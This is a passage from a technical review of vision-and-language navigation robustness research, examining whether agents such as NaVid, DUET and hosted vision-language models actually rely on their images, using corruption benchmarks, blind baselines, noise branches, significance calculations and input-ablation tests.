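The researchers think that training on corrupted images improved ETPNav's use of colour. The training could also have taught the agent to ignore colour when depth and the instruction were more reliable. Either change would raise the retention score.

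They then tested the image corruptions on a real robot in a laboratory. With clean images, ETPNav and Uni-NaVid each reached the goal in 25 steps. With noisy low-light images and with black frames, Uni-NaVid failed, while ETPNav reached the goal in 50 and 52 steps, respectively. After training on corrupted images, it needed 42 and 46 steps.

### Foggy rooms and missed stops

*FlowDec* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested NaVid under twelve corruptions in the free-movement versions of R2R and RxR. On R2R, success fell from 41.4% to between 17.3% (fog) and 34.5% (a change in brightness). On RxR, it fell from 45.7% to between 29.2% (fog) and 42.3% (motion blur).

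NaVid retained an average of about 62% of its success on R2R and 77% on RxR across the twelve corruptions. RxR instructions are much longer, so the agent may have gotten more of the route from the text. If so, retention depends on what other information the agent has as well as on how well it handles damaged images.

Zhang and Chen attribute the large losses from fog and snow to the absence of these conditions from the training data, which included many examples of lighting changes and motion blur. The unfamiliar-input problem applies here too, because an agent may fail in fog even when the doorway is still visible.

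They also built a program, FlowDec, that cleans up each image before NaVid receives it. Under the six most damaging corruptions, it raised average success from about 21.6% to 27.0% on R2R and from 30.7% to 33.6% on RxR. Some other image-cleaning programs lowered success. SCUNet, for example, reduced it from 28.0% to 18.8% on R2R with heavily compressed images. Zhang and Chen argue that NaVid needs images that are consistent from frame to frame, and that cleaning each frame separately can make the same wall change appearance as the agent moves.

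Other recent agents also fail more often when their images are degraded. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that motion blur reduced StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%, and a swinging viewpoint reduced it to 20.1%. Changes in lighting or camera height typically reduced the success rates of StreamVLN and a second agent, JanusVLN, by only about 10%.

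An older agent, HAMT, lost less on the R2R navigation graph. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (Kang, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) tested it under five corruptions at severity 3 out of 5. Its success rate fell from 66.2% to 62.6% in low light, the least damaging corruption, and to 51.7% with speckle noise, the most damaging.

With speckle noise, a faster version of HAMT that skips much of the image processing passed within 3 metres of the goal in 61.4% of episodes but stopped there in only 40.9%. With clean images, the figures were 72.0% and 60.4%. In one example, the faster agent should have stopped at the top of some stairs but walked on into the next room, where it kept turning until it reached the episode's step limit. The ordinary HAMT agent stopped correctly.

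Kang and colleagues suggest that their changes to the agent mainly affect its ability to recognise places, not its ability to move between them. This is plausible, since an agent can follow a route by its turns but may need to see the stairs to know where to stop. But the faster agent's paths were also longer in the noisy episodes, averaging 18.1 metres compared with 12.9. A longer path is more likely to pass the goal by accident, so the 61.4% may overstate the agent's ability to find it.

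### Sensitive to the image, but to which part?

A large drop in performance on degraded images doesn't show whether the agent was looking for the stairs, following the edge of a carpet, or reacting to an unfamiliar pattern of noise.

Makowski and colleagues checked this more directly in four current agents. They blurred small groups of image patches and measured how much each agent's planned movement changed. People had separately marked the parts of each image that mattered for the next move. Of the 1% of pixels whose blurring changed an agent's planned movement most, 48% to 66% lay in the marked areas, compared with 34% to 40% of the top half of pixels.

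The agents were therefore more sensitive to relevant areas than expected by chance, but much of their sensitivity was to areas that people considered irrelevant. People's marks are also an imperfect standard, since an agent might navigate well using something people overlook.

Sensitivity also doesn't predict how far an agent's success rate will fall. In another test, Makowski and colleagues blurred the agents' stored images of earlier views, starting with the oldest. AwareVLN's planned movements generally changed less than NaVILA's, yet blurring 90% of the stored images reduced AwareVLN's success rate from 58.2% to 15.7%, the largest drop among the four agents. CorrectNav's movements changed substantially, but its success rate fell only from 56.0% to 35.8%. The researchers think success depends mainly on how well an agent recovers using its other inputs.

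### Two agents with the same corruption curve

Suppose two agents must follow the instruction "go down the hall and through the red door". The hall has two doors, and in this benchmark the red one is usually nearer. One agent has only a colour camera and looks for the red door, which it can recognise even in a badly blurred image. The other has colour and depth cameras but has learned to go through the nearest opening that its depth camera shows.

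| Test | Colour-guided agent | Depth-guided agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 60% | 60% |
| Moderate blur | 58% | 58% |
| Severe blur | 55% | 55% |
| Retrained without colour images | 5% | 56% |
| Door colours swapped, success at the new red door | 57% | 6% |

*Invented success rates for two hypothetical agents.*

A corruption benchmark would give both agents the same high retention score, the colour-guided agent because its vision is robust and the depth-guided agent because its behaviour hardly depends on colour. Testing more kinds of blur or more severity levels might never distinguish them.

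Retraining each agent without colour images shows whether it relies on them. The colour-guided agent can no longer find its way, so the 55% it scored under severe blur must have come from information in the blurred images. The depth-guided agent performs almost as well as before. The baseline has to remove only the input that the benchmark degrades, because removing the depth images as well would not show whether colour mattered.

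This control is limited because the colour-guided agent, if it also had a depth camera, might learn the nearest-opening trick when retrained without colour, and could then reach 56% too.

Swapping the colours of the doors works even then, because the correct action is now to go through the farther door, and only the agent that looks for red will do so. Corrupting the image can't test this because it leaves the correct action unchanged.

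A blind baseline also makes retention scores easier to interpret. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of episodes with clean images, 50% with blurred images and 45% after retraining without images. Blurring removes 10 of the 15 percentage points that clean images added over the blind baseline, even though a retention score of 0.83 (50/60) makes the agent look robust.

### Which studies can tell the difference?

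The corruption tests in RobustNav, NavTrust and FlowDec, and those by Kang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, compare clean and degraded images. None includes a blind baseline or an image change that alters the correct action. RobustNav's comparison of agents with and without depth comes closest to a blind baseline, but it adds a sensor instead of removing the colour camera.

The missing control matters for claims about robust vision. Wang and colleagues report that motion blur reduced the performance of their own agent, StereoNav, by only 8.2%, compared with 38.1% for StreamVLN and 89.6% for JanusVLN. They credit its two cameras and its training to estimate depth. But StereoNav, unlike the other agents, also receives the target's approximate or exact location, drawn onto its images as a red point, or as a cue at the edge when the target is out of view. It may do well under blur because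 it is given the direction to the target. Testing a version with the location but no view of the building would show how well it can navigate from the location alone.

There is at least indirect evidence that NaVid uses what it sees. Krantz and colleagues' blind agent succeeded in 0% of free-movement R2R episodes, while NaVid succeeded in 17.3% in fog. NaVid probably got some useful information from the foggy images, even if it was only where the walls were. But a blind version of NaVid might do better than 0%.

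Outside navigation, *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) adds this kind of check to a corruption benchmark for general vision-language models. Its "visual gain" measure is meant to distinguish answers that rely on the image from those a model could produce from language patterns alone.

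## Why can noisy images raise an agent's score?

Most agents in the corruption tests did worse on damaged images. Zhang and colleagues reported the reverse for an agent built on DUET. Its SPL in new buildings rose from 35.75% to 36.92% after they added predictors that received random numbers in place of image features. They concluded that random noise can "significantly enhance" navigation in new buildings, but did not establish why.

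However, the agent's original predictors still received its images, and only the additional predictors received noise. When the additional predictors received ordinary images instead, SPL rose further, to about 38%. The agent therefore probably benefited from having more predictors, and noise was one of the less useful inputs for them. The gain from noise is also small enough to be due to chance.

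### How DUET chooses a move

DUET dates from 2022, but newer work such as *NavQ* (2025) still builds on it. DUET chooses a move by combining the outputs of two parallel predictors, called branches.

The local branch processes the agent's current viewpoint in detail. It receives the instruction, each of the 36 views, each object, and their positions. It then scores the neighbouring viewpoints and the option of stopping.

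The global branch uses the map that DUET builds as it moves. It averages everything the agent has seen of a place into one list of numbers, so it loses most of the detail. But it can score every place the agent has seen but not yet visited, including places several moves back.

Chen and colleagues combine the two scores for each place i as follows:

s_i = σ · s_i(global) + (1 − σ) · s_i(local)

The agent recalculates σ, a number between 0 and 1, at every step. The local branch has no score for distant places, so DUET gives them all the same "backtrack" score, which is the sum of the local scores of the neighbouring viewpoints the agent has already visited.

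Suppose σ is 0.4, and the bedroom next door has a global score of 2 and a local score of 1. Its combined score is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.4. A corridor that the agent passed three moves ago has a global score of 4 and a backtrack score of 0.5. Its combined score is 1.9, so the agent goes back to the corridor.

DUET often backtracks when its instructions don't describe the route. It backtracked in 48.6% of REVERIE episodes in unseen buildings, compared with 23.2% on R2R, where the instructions describe each step (Chen, Guhur and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Material for “Think Global, Act Local”*).

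### Four inputs and two extra branches

Zhang and colleagues gave DUET's branches four kinds of view features:

- The original features are 768 numbers per view from CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions.
- The depth features come from an exact depth image of the same view.
- The blended features mix the correct view with a view that doesn't belong there: v = (1 − γ) · v_original + γ · v_other, with γ = 0.5.
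- The random features are 768 random numbers between 0 and 1.

Before Zhang and colleagues revised the paper in 2025, it used a slightly different blending formula, v_original + γ · v_other, which keeps the correct view at full strength. With either formula, a blended view still contains a good deal of correct information, unlike the random numbers, which contain none. The random numbers also replace the output of the vision network, so the agent never processes a noisy picture.

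Every branch keeps its other inputs, including the object features, even when its view features are noise.

In some experiments, the researchers changed the input of one of DUET's own two branches. In others, they left those alone and added a second global branch, a second local branch, or both. A small network then decides how much weight each branch gets. It gives each of the four branches a number z between 0 and 1 and converts these into weights:

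λ_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

Because z stays between 0 and 1, no branch can get more than e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of another. An added local branch therefore gets at least 1/(1 + e), or about 27%, of the weight that the two local branches share. If the program follows this formula, the agent can't use the weights to switch off a branch that receives noise, but the branch can still become harmless by giving every move nearly the same score.

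The paper omits several details that matter for interpreting the result, including what input the branches received in testing. It describes the altered inputs only as a change "during training". An added branch needs some input, so the most natural guess is that a branch trained on noise also received noise in testing.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the researchers drew new random numbers each time or gave each view one fixed set. A fixed set would identify the view, so the agent could memorise that a particular set in a training building means "turn right", although this wouldn't help it in a new building. The paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars, so each score may come from a single run.

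### Replacing images with noise lowered the score

When noise replaced the view features in DUET's own local branch, the agent did worse.

| Branches and their view features | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Original in both branches | 51.55 | 35.75 |
| Blended in the global branch, original in the local branch | 53.20 | 37.33 |
| Original in the global branch, noise in the local branch | 48.65 | 34.74 |
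| Global branch alone | 43.88 | 33.04 |

*Results on REVERIE in unseen buildings, in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Noise in the local branch lowered success by 2.9 points, so the agent had been getting something useful from the images there. But success was still 4.8 points higher with a noisy local branch than with no local branch. That difference probably came from the branch's remaining inputs, such as the objects and their positions, since the random numbers can't have supplied it.

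Blended views in the global branch raised success by 1.65 points. This gain is less surprising than one from pure noise, because a blended view is partly correct and the local branch still received the original view.

### Adding branches raised it

| View features in the added branches | SPL | Gain over DUET |
|---|---|---|
| No added branches | 35.75 | – |
| Noise | 36.92 | 1.17 |
| Original, one global and one local branch | 37.66 | 1.91 |
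| Original, one branch only | 38.09 | 2.34 |
| Depth, one local branch only | 38.82 | 3.07 |
| Blended, one global and one local branch | 39.80 | 4.05 |

*SPL on REVERIE in unseen buildings, in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues. The figure for a single original branch is the better of two.*

The agent scores higher with an added branch for noisy images than with no added branch, as in plain DUET, but lower than with the original images. The comparison with the original images holds the number of branches fixed more closely, and it suggests that the noise itself did not help.

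The blended views raised SPL by 2.1 points more than the same number of branches with original images, but the agent's success rate was 52.29%, only 0.74 points above DUET's. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of successful episodes, which rose from 0.69 to 0.76. If efficiency had stayed at 0.69, the extra successes would have added only about half a point of SPL, so the other 3.5 points of the gain over DUET came from shorter paths.

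The same pattern appears in the test set, which has 16 further buildings. There the agent with blended branches had a higher SPL than the published DUET (39.53% against 36.06%) but a slightly lower success rate (51.97% against 52.51%). Part of the SPL gain probably comes from CLIP, since the published DUET used an older vision network. On the validation buildings, switching to CLIP without adding branches raised SPL by 2 points.

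On R2R, SPL barely rose, from 63.18% to 63.19%, while the success rate rose from 71.99% to 72.71%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images contribute less on R2R because its instructions are detailed. They also suggest that scores on R2R are already close to the maximum, which is unconvincing because the agent fails in more than a quarter of episodes. Another possible reason is that the gain on REVERIE came mostly from shorter paths. DUET backtracks about half as often on R2R, so it has fewer detours to eliminate.

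The researchers also added blended branches to two other map-building agents, LAD and DSRG. On REVERIE, LAD's SPL rose by 1.8 points while its success rate fell slightly. DSRG's success rate rose by 2.8 points, but its SPL rose by only 0.5. The researchers report that DSRG's SPL on R2R rose by 0.95 points from a baseline of 61%, but another of the paper's tables gives that baseline as 62%, which would leave no gain.

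### Noise as a regulariser

Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise may act as a regulariser, something in training that discourages a model from fitting the peculiarities of its training data. DUET trains in only 60 buildings on REVERIE, so it could learn many details that are specific to those buildings.

A linear model shows how noise can do this. The model predicts a number y from features x by giving each feature a weight, so its prediction is w·x. During training, we add random noise ε to the features. The noise has an average of zero and a variance of σ², and is independent for each feature. (This σ has nothing to do with DUET's fusion weight.) The expected squared error is then:

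E[(y − w·(x + ε))²] = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x) · E[w·ε] + E[(w·ε)²]

The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. In the last term, the noise in different features is independent, so only the squares remain, and they add up to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. This leaves:

E[(y − w·(x + ε))²] = (y − w·x)² + σ²‖w‖²

Training with noise is therefore the same, on average, as training on clean data with a penalty on large weights. In 1995 Christopher Bishop showed that a similar result holds for neural networks when the noise is small.

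Suppose a model recognises bedrooms, and in its training buildings the features for "bed" and "pillow" always have the same value. Predicting 2 × bed and predicting bed + pillow then give identical results on clean data. With noise variance σ² = 0.25, the first has a penalty of 0.25 × 2², or 1, and the second 0.25 × (1² + 1²), or 0.5. Training with noise therefore favours using both features, which is safer in a new building where the bed looks unusual.

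Blended views could work this way, because the wrong view disturbs the features of the correct one. But the disturbance isn't random noise, and averaging in the global branch may remove some of it.

The argument doesn't carry over to an added branch that receives only noise. In a linear version of that agent, the prediction is w·x + u·ε, where w contains the weights on the images and u the weights on the noise. With the same kind of noise as before, the expected squared error is:

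(y − w·x)² + σ²‖u‖²

The penalty now falls entirely on u, so the model learns to ignore the noise, and nothing discourages it from relying too heavily on one feature of the image. DUET is nonlinear and its branches interact when combined, so noise in one branch could still affect what the others learn. But the standard argument for noise as a regulariser gives no reason to expect this effect.

Other work also suggests that altering images in training can help. *Frequency-Enhanced Data Augmentation for Vision-and-Language Navigation* alters training images so that only part of their fine detail matches the instruction. It reports better scores on R2R, REVERIE and two other benchmarks without adding any parameters, so the gains don't come from a larger network. Zhang and colleagues list this method's SPL on REVERIE as 35.90%, compared with 33.73% for the published DUET, again with little change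 in success rate.

*FantasyVLN* (2026) applies a milder version to a newer kind of agent. During training, it randomly drops some of the agent's earlier images but never changes the three current ones, so the agent can still see the correct move.

However, damaged training images don't generally help. *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2023) added training routes from two large collections of scanned buildings, where many of the rendered images were faulty. Repairing the images noticeably improved the agent for both collections.

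A regulariser typically narrows the gap in performance between buildings used in training and new ones. In Zhang and colleagues' results, added branches with original images did this more than blended ones. On REVERIE, the original-image branches lowered SPL in seen buildings from 68.03% to 64.05% and raised it in unseen ones, while the blended branches raised it in both. On R2R, blended branches raised SPL from 69% to 74% in seen buildings and left it unchanged in unseen ones, widening the gap that a regulariser should narrow.

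### Extra branches and averaging

An added branch gives the agent more parameters and another prediction to combine with the others. Combining predictions often helps even when they all come from the same information, because different predictors make different mistakes. If two predictors have errors with the same variance s² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a variance of:

s² · (1 + ρ) / 2

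If they always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and averaging gains nothing. If ρ is 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter.

Hu and colleagues measured this effect on R2R by training two copies of an agent from different random starting values and averaging the scores they gave each possible move. A pair of sighted Self-Monitoring agents succeeded in 43.5% of episodes in unseen buildings, compared with 40.5% for a single agent, though the pair received no additional information.

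Averaging is the simplest explanation for most of the results on DUET. A branch with original images helped, and a branch with noise helped less, as averaging would predict given that the noisy branch has less information. The noisy branch's prediction is still somewhat useful because it receives the instruction, objects and positions.

Extra parameters alone are a weaker explanation. A larger network usually fits its training buildings better, but adding branches that received the original images lowered SPL in seen buildings by 4 points.

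Averaging doesn't explain why blended views did better than original images in the same number of branches. A blended branch may make mistakes that differ more from those of the original branches, which would lower ρ. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that the diversity of the branches matters. They could have tested this by measuring how often the branches disagree.

### A branch that navigates without images

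The branch with noise may also have learned something that the original branches neglect, because it can't use the views and has to learn as much as possible from the instruction and the layout.

Hu and colleagues found good evidence for this in older agents when they compared pairs of one agent with images and one without to pairs in which both agents were of the same kind.

| Pair of agents | Speaker-Follower | Self-Monitoring |
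|---|---|---|
| Two without images | 35.1 | 41.0 |
| Two with images | 32.1 | 43.5 |
| One with images, one without | 39.5 | 46.9 |
| Two with object labels | 35.4 | 45.2 |
| One with object labels, one without images | 38.4 | 43.4 |
| Two with images and object labels | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| One with images and object labels, one without either | 43.1 | 46.4 |

*Success rate on R2R in unseen buildings, in per cent, from Hu and colleagues.*

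A pair of Self-Monitoring agents scored 3.4 points higher when only one had images than when both did. Averaging alone can't explain this, since both pairs contain two agents. A partner without images was better than a second partner with images in four of the six comparisons, and slightly worse in the other two.

Training the predictors together helped further. Hu and colleagues built a Self-Monitoring agent with a shared network for reading the instruction and three separate predictors, one using images, one using object labels and one using neither. This agent succeeded in 51.9% of episodes. An agent with a single predictor that used both images and object labels had the same information but succeeded in only 39.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that separating the inputs forces an agent to learn from each.

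The four-branch DUET resembles this design, and its local branch remained useful when noise replaced the views. But it is only an inference that the added noise branches helped DUET the way blind agents helped Self-Monitoring, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test how well those branches navigate on their own or whether they succeed on different episodes.

There are two reasons to doubt that a noisy branch helps by acting as a blind expert. First, Hu's blind partners usually helped more than a second sighted agent, whereas noise in DUET's added branches helped less than original images. Second, REVERIE's instructions don't describe a route, which a blind expert would need, so we would expect larger gains on R2R. However, the R2R result is only for blended branches, so it isn't a direct test of noise.

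### How much luck could contribute

The unseen REVERIE buildings have 3,521 instructions, and the agent succeeds or fails on each. If we treat these as a random sample, the standard error of a success rate p is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. For DUET this is:

√(0.5155 × 0.4845 / 3,521) = 0.0084, or 0.84 points

The agent with blended views in its global branch has almost the same standard error. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 times as large, or 1.19 points, and the gain of 1.65 points would be about 1.4 standard errors. If the agents were equally good, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about one time in six.

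This calculation is too cautious in one way, because both agents faced the same instructions. Episodes that both complete or both fail don't contribute to the difference. If d is the share of episodes on which only one of them succeeds, and g is the gain, the standard error is:

√((d − g²) / N)

If the agents disagree on 20% of episodes, the standard error is 0.75 points and the gain is 2.2 standard errors. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error is 0.92 points and the gain is 1.8 standard errors. The gain passes the usual threshold of 1.96 only if the agents disagree on fewer than about a quarter of episodes, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the disagreement rate.

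The calculation is not cautious enough in another way, because all 3,521 instructions come from only 10 buildings. An agent that happens to suit one large house can gain on hundreds of instructions at once.

SPL needs a different calculation because an episode can score anywhere between 0 and 1. Its exact standard error depends on the individual scores, but with an average of 35.75% it is at most 0.81 points. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is at most about 1.15 points. The 1.17-point gain from noise could be as little as one standard error. The 4.05-point gain from blended branches is at least 3.5 standard errors, so the choice of episodes alone is unlikely to explain it.

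Random variation in training can also produce a difference. An agent trained twice will score differently each time, and only repeated runs can show by how much. Chen and colleagues changed only how much weight DUET's training gave to copying expert routes, and SPL ranged from 32.38% to 33.73%. That range is wider than the gain from noisy images, though some of it may reflect real differences between the settings.

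Luck matters more when the best result is chosen from many. Each added branch, global or local, could be absent or have one of four inputs, which gives 24 extended agents to compare with DUET. If all 24 were equally good and their SPL varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best would score about 1.4 points above their average. Chen and colleagues also chose which stage of DUET's training to report by its SPL in the unseen validation buildings. If later researchers did the same, every score from those buildings is a little too high, especially for agents with noisier training.

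*Trajectory Diversity Driven Robust Vision and Language Navigation* (2026) attributes a gain of similar size, 1.71 points of SPL on REVERIE, to its new training method. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether a gain this small comes from the method.

The evidence for blended branches is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues chose them on the validation buildings and the branches also did well in the test buildings. The gain from noise has not been confirmed this way.

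### Telling the explanations apart

A single experiment could separate these explanations by retraining DUET with one added local branch and varying only that branch's input. Each version would need perhaps ten training runs with different random starting values, and the researchers would have to choose when to stop training without using the test buildings.

| What the added branch receives | If noise regularises | If averaging helps | If a non-visual expert helps |
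|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and other inputs | Little or no gain | Largest gain | Some gain |
| New noise at each step and other inputs | Gain | Smaller gain | Largest gain |
| The same constant numbers in every view, and other inputs | Little or no gain | About the same as noise | About the same as noise |
| New noise at each step and nothing else | Gain | No gain | No gain |

*Expected change in SPL compared with DUET without an added branch.*

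If luck is responsible, the average gain from noise will shrink towards zero as the number of runs grows.

The constant numbers are the most informative condition. They contain no more information about the building than noise does, but they don't vary, so they can't act as regularisation. If they raise the score as much as noise does, the gain doesn't depend on randomness. The last row tests whether the gain comes from the instruction, objects and positions, which Zhang and colleagues left in place throughout.

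More than one explanation may be true, in which case the results would fall between the columns. On the existing evidence, averaging best explains the gains from added branches with original images. It could also explain the gain from noise, if that gain is real. Blended views may also help as a regulariser, but the results in seen buildings don't fit that explanation well.

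## Which tests show that an agent acts on what the image contains?

Most of the tests so far compare scores over whole episodes, in which many decisions produce one success or failure. A more direct test changes only the image at a single moment and checks whether the next action changes as it should. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) ran a series of such comparisons, which they call an input-ablation battery, in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*.

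The tests used general vision-language models, not trained navigation agents. The models had to control a simulated car or drone with only a written prompt as instruction. In the car task, a model received an overhead image of the road and answered LEFT, RIGHT, STRAIGHT, SLOW or STOP. The most detailed results cover five models that run on remote servers. Each received 144 frames from four scenarios: light traffic, dense traffic, a merge and a blocked lane.

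### One frame, eight conditions

The model first receives the real frame, and its answer becomes the reference. The prompt then stays the same while the image changes.

- **The same image again.** Many hosted models vary their answers even at the setting that should make them repeatable. Asking twice shows how often an answer changes for no reason.
- **A grey rectangle.** If the model gives the same answer to grey as to a road, it may not be reading the image. It may also have a good reason to stop in both cases.
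- **Random coloured pixels.** Cosmos3, one of the hosted models, answered SLOW to grey and STOP to noise, so it reacts to pixels even when they don't form a scene.
- **Another frame from the same scenario.** This looks like an ordinary road, so a different answer probably comes from where the vehicles are.
- **A frame from another scenario.** This tests whether the kind of scene matters, for example a blocked lane instead of light traffic.
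- **No image.** Comparing this with grey separates the presence of an image from its content. SmolVLM, a small model, gave its usual answer to 90.3% of grey rectangles but only 9.7% of the time with no image. It mattered far more that there was a picture than what the picture showed.
- **A mirrored image.** LEFT should become RIGHT and RIGHT should become LEFT, while the other three answers should stay the same.

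Only the mirrored image has a known correct answer that differs from the original image's. Under the definitions used here, mirroring tests grounding, while the other conditions mostly test sensitivity.

The road runs across the picture, so the car's left and right correspond to the top and bottom of the image. De Curtò and colleagues therefore mirror each frame top to bottom. Flipping it left to right would reverse the direction of travel instead.

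Using several replacements also helps with the problem of unfamiliar images. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about vertical relations between objects, such as which is higher. The model was right 59% of the time with the correct image and 60% with a grey one. Black images, noise, scrambled images and real images from the wrong question all led to the same conclusion, so the result isn't specific to grey images.

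### Turning the answers into scores

de Curtò and colleagues define agreement as the share of frames on which the model's action matches its own action for the real frame. Agreement compares the model with itself, so a model can agree perfectly and be wrong every time. The image-dependence index (IDI) is the share of frames on which grey changes the action:

IDI = 1 − agreement(real, grey)

The noise floor, s, is the share of frames on which the model gives a different answer to the identical image. Subtracting it gives an adjusted index:

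adjusted IDI = IDI − s

The researchers also distrust a model's index if it is no more than 1.5 times the noise floor.

IDI can miss real dependence on images. A synthetic program that made its decisions from the pixels had an IDI of only 0.083, probably because most frames called for the same action that it chose for grey. The researchers therefore rely mainly on Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the mix of actions depends on the condition:

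V = √(χ² / (N · (min(r, c) − 1)))

N is the number of answers, r the number of conditions and c the number of different actions. χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the condition made no difference. V is 0 when every condition produces the same mix of actions and 1 when the link between condition and action is as strong as possible. The synthetic program had a V of 0.61.

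Neither IDI nor V shows whether the model responds to the right thing in the image. For that, the researchers used the simulator's record of the distance g to the vehicle ahead. They sorted the real frames into four groups by distance and calculated the mutual information between the action and the distance:

I(A; g) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of frames with action a and distance group b. The result is 0 bits if knowing the action doesn't help predict the distance group. Small samples almost never give exactly 0, so the researchers shuffled the distances among the frames 5,000 times to see how large a value chance could produce. To count as grounded in distance, a model also had to respond to whether a vehicle was within 18 metres, and to brake at shorter distances than those at which it proceeded.

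| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Cosmos3 | MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different answer to the same image (s) | 0.021 | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.792 |
| Agreement with grey | 0.396 | 0.222 | 0.000 | 0.229 |
| Agreement with noise | 0.396 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.188 |
| Agreement with another scenario | 0.333 | 0.479 | 0.986 | 0.208 |
| Agreement with no image | 0.396 | 0.222 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
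| IDI | 0.604 | 0.778 | 1.000 | 0.771 |
| Adjusted IDI | 0.583 | 0.653 | 1.000 | −0.021 |
| Cramér's V | 0.502 | 0.557 | 0.710 | 0.302 |
| Mutual information with distance, in bits | 0.408 | 0.198 | 0.028 | 0.122 |
| Correct left–right swaps | 0 of 50 | 0 of 13 | No directions given | 9 of 40 |

*Selected results for four hosted models, from de Curtò and colleagues.*

Missing answers can distort these scores. One model gave no usable answer for 54 of 144 grey frames, compared with one real frame. Its V was 0.46 when "no answer" was counted as an action, but 0 when missing answers were excluded. The fifth hosted model, Kimi-K2.6, reached its output limit before answering on 28.2% of calls, and the researchers drew no conclusions about it.

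### Kimi-K3 and the noise floor

Replacing the road with grey changed Kimi-K3's action no more often than showing it the identical image again. The action changed on 77.1% of frames with the grey replacement and on 79.2% with the repeated image, a difference of −2.1 percentage points. The 77.1% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the model depends on the image.

This correction shows that the original index was misleading, but it can't show that Kimi-K3 ignores its images. Suppose the model chooses action a with probability p_a for a real frame and q_a for a grey one. Two answers to the real frame agree with probability Σp_a², and answers to the real and grey frames agree with probability Σp_a·q_a. On average, then:

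IDI − s = Σp_a² − Σp_a·q_a

If the model picks evenly among five actions on real frames, every p_a is 0.2 and both sums equal 0.2. The adjusted index is then zero even if the model always stops when it receives a grey image. Such a model would choose different actions on repeated runs of the same frame 80% of the time, which is almost exactly Kimi-K3's rate. The 1.5-times rule can't detect the response to grey either, because no index can pass once s is above two-thirds.

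Other evidence suggests that Kimi-K3's answers to road frames were close to random. It swapped left and right in 9 of 40 mirrored cases (22.5%), close to the 20% expected from choosing randomly among five actions. The mutual information between distance group and action was 0.122 bits, but with 144 frames, four distance groups and five actions, we would expect about 0.06 bits by chance.

de Curtò and colleagues classify it as a random policy with respect to the image. That is fair for the road frames, but Cramér's V was clearly above chance (p < 0.0001), so the model probably did respond somewhat differently to some of the conditions. They also limit the claim to the settings they used. With a smaller output limit, the model ran out of room on 60% of calls. With a larger limit and a fixed answer format, it nearly always answered, but inconsistently.

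### Seeing distance but not direction

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's actions varied with the distance to the vehicle ahead. The median distance was 5.0 metres when it chose STOP, 26.8 metres when it chose SLOW and 33.2 metres when it chose LEFT. The prompt didn't ask for this order. The model almost always gave the same answer when shown the same image again, so random variation between runs can't explain the pattern.

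MiniCPM-V-4.5 has the highest possible IDI, above Qwen's, but it hardly used what was in the frame. It answered SLOW to 142 of the 144 real frames and STRAIGHT to the other two. It answered STOP to every grey frame, noise frame and prompt without an image. When it received a road image from a different scenario, its answer stayed the same 98.6% of the time. It could tell a road from a blank or noisy image, but its actions had no significant relation to the traffic.

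IDI ranks these models the wrong way round because it depends heavily on what a model does when given a grey image. Qwen stopped for every grey image and for 57 of the 144 real frames, so its actions on grey and real images matched at a rate of 57/144, or 0.396. If more of the real frames had shown a vehicle close ahead, Qwen would have stopped more often and its IDI would have been lower, even though it was using the image in the same way.

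Qwen chose LEFT for 50 real frames, so it should have chosen RIGHT when they were mirrored. Instead, it chose SLOW for 25 of the mirrored frames, LEFT for 24 and STOP for one. It never chose RIGHT for any image in any condition. de Curtò and colleagues conclude that for Qwen, LEFT means something like "the road is clear, go around" and isn't really a choice of side.

The mirror test assumes that neither side is better in general. Drivers in many countries overtake on the left, so a model that reads the image correctly might choose LEFT whenever both sides are free, and keep choosing it after a flip. This could explain some of the 24 unchanged answers. It doesn't explain the 25 frames on which Qwen slowed down, since flipping the image doesn't change the distance to the vehicle ahead.

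Zero swaps out of 50 is strong evidence that Qwen rarely swaps correctly. If the frames were independent, a true rate above about 6% would be unlikely to produce this result. They are not fully independent, because the 144 frames come from only 12 combinations of scenario and starting conditions.

The evidence on Cosmos3 is weaker, and the reported numbers conflict. The paper reports 0 correct swaps out of 13 for Cosmos3, but the breakdown of answers lists RIGHT for two of the mirrored LEFT frames, which would make at least two swaps correct. It also lists nine answers for eight RIGHT frames.

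### Driving well without looking

A model can also get a good driving score without using the image. De Curtò and colleagues ran several simple policies through 32 simulated drives each. One always chose the same action, one chose at random, and a scripted controller used the true positions of the vehicles.

| Policy | Average distance | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Always SLOW | 514 m | 3.1% |
| Scripted, with true positions | 445 m | 37.5% |
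| Random | 339 m | 78.1% |
| Always LEFT | 211 m | 87.5% |
| Always RIGHT | 197 m | 100% |
| Always STRAIGHT | 146 m | 100% |

*Results for the simulated car, from de Curtò and colleagues.*

The policy that always slowed down crashed once in 32 drives, while the scripted controller crashed 12 times. The slow policy also travelled further and earned more reward. So a model that drives safely in this simulator may only have learned to answer SLOW, or may do so by chance.

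Knowing where the vehicles are may still be useful. The scripted controller is a weak reference because it drives straight at high speed by default, which causes collisions. A better program with the same information might easily beat constant slowing. The simulator's STOP action also does the same thing as SLOW, so a cautious policy avoids the drawbacks of a complete halt. The comparison still counts against the driving score, because a policy with no input did so well on it.

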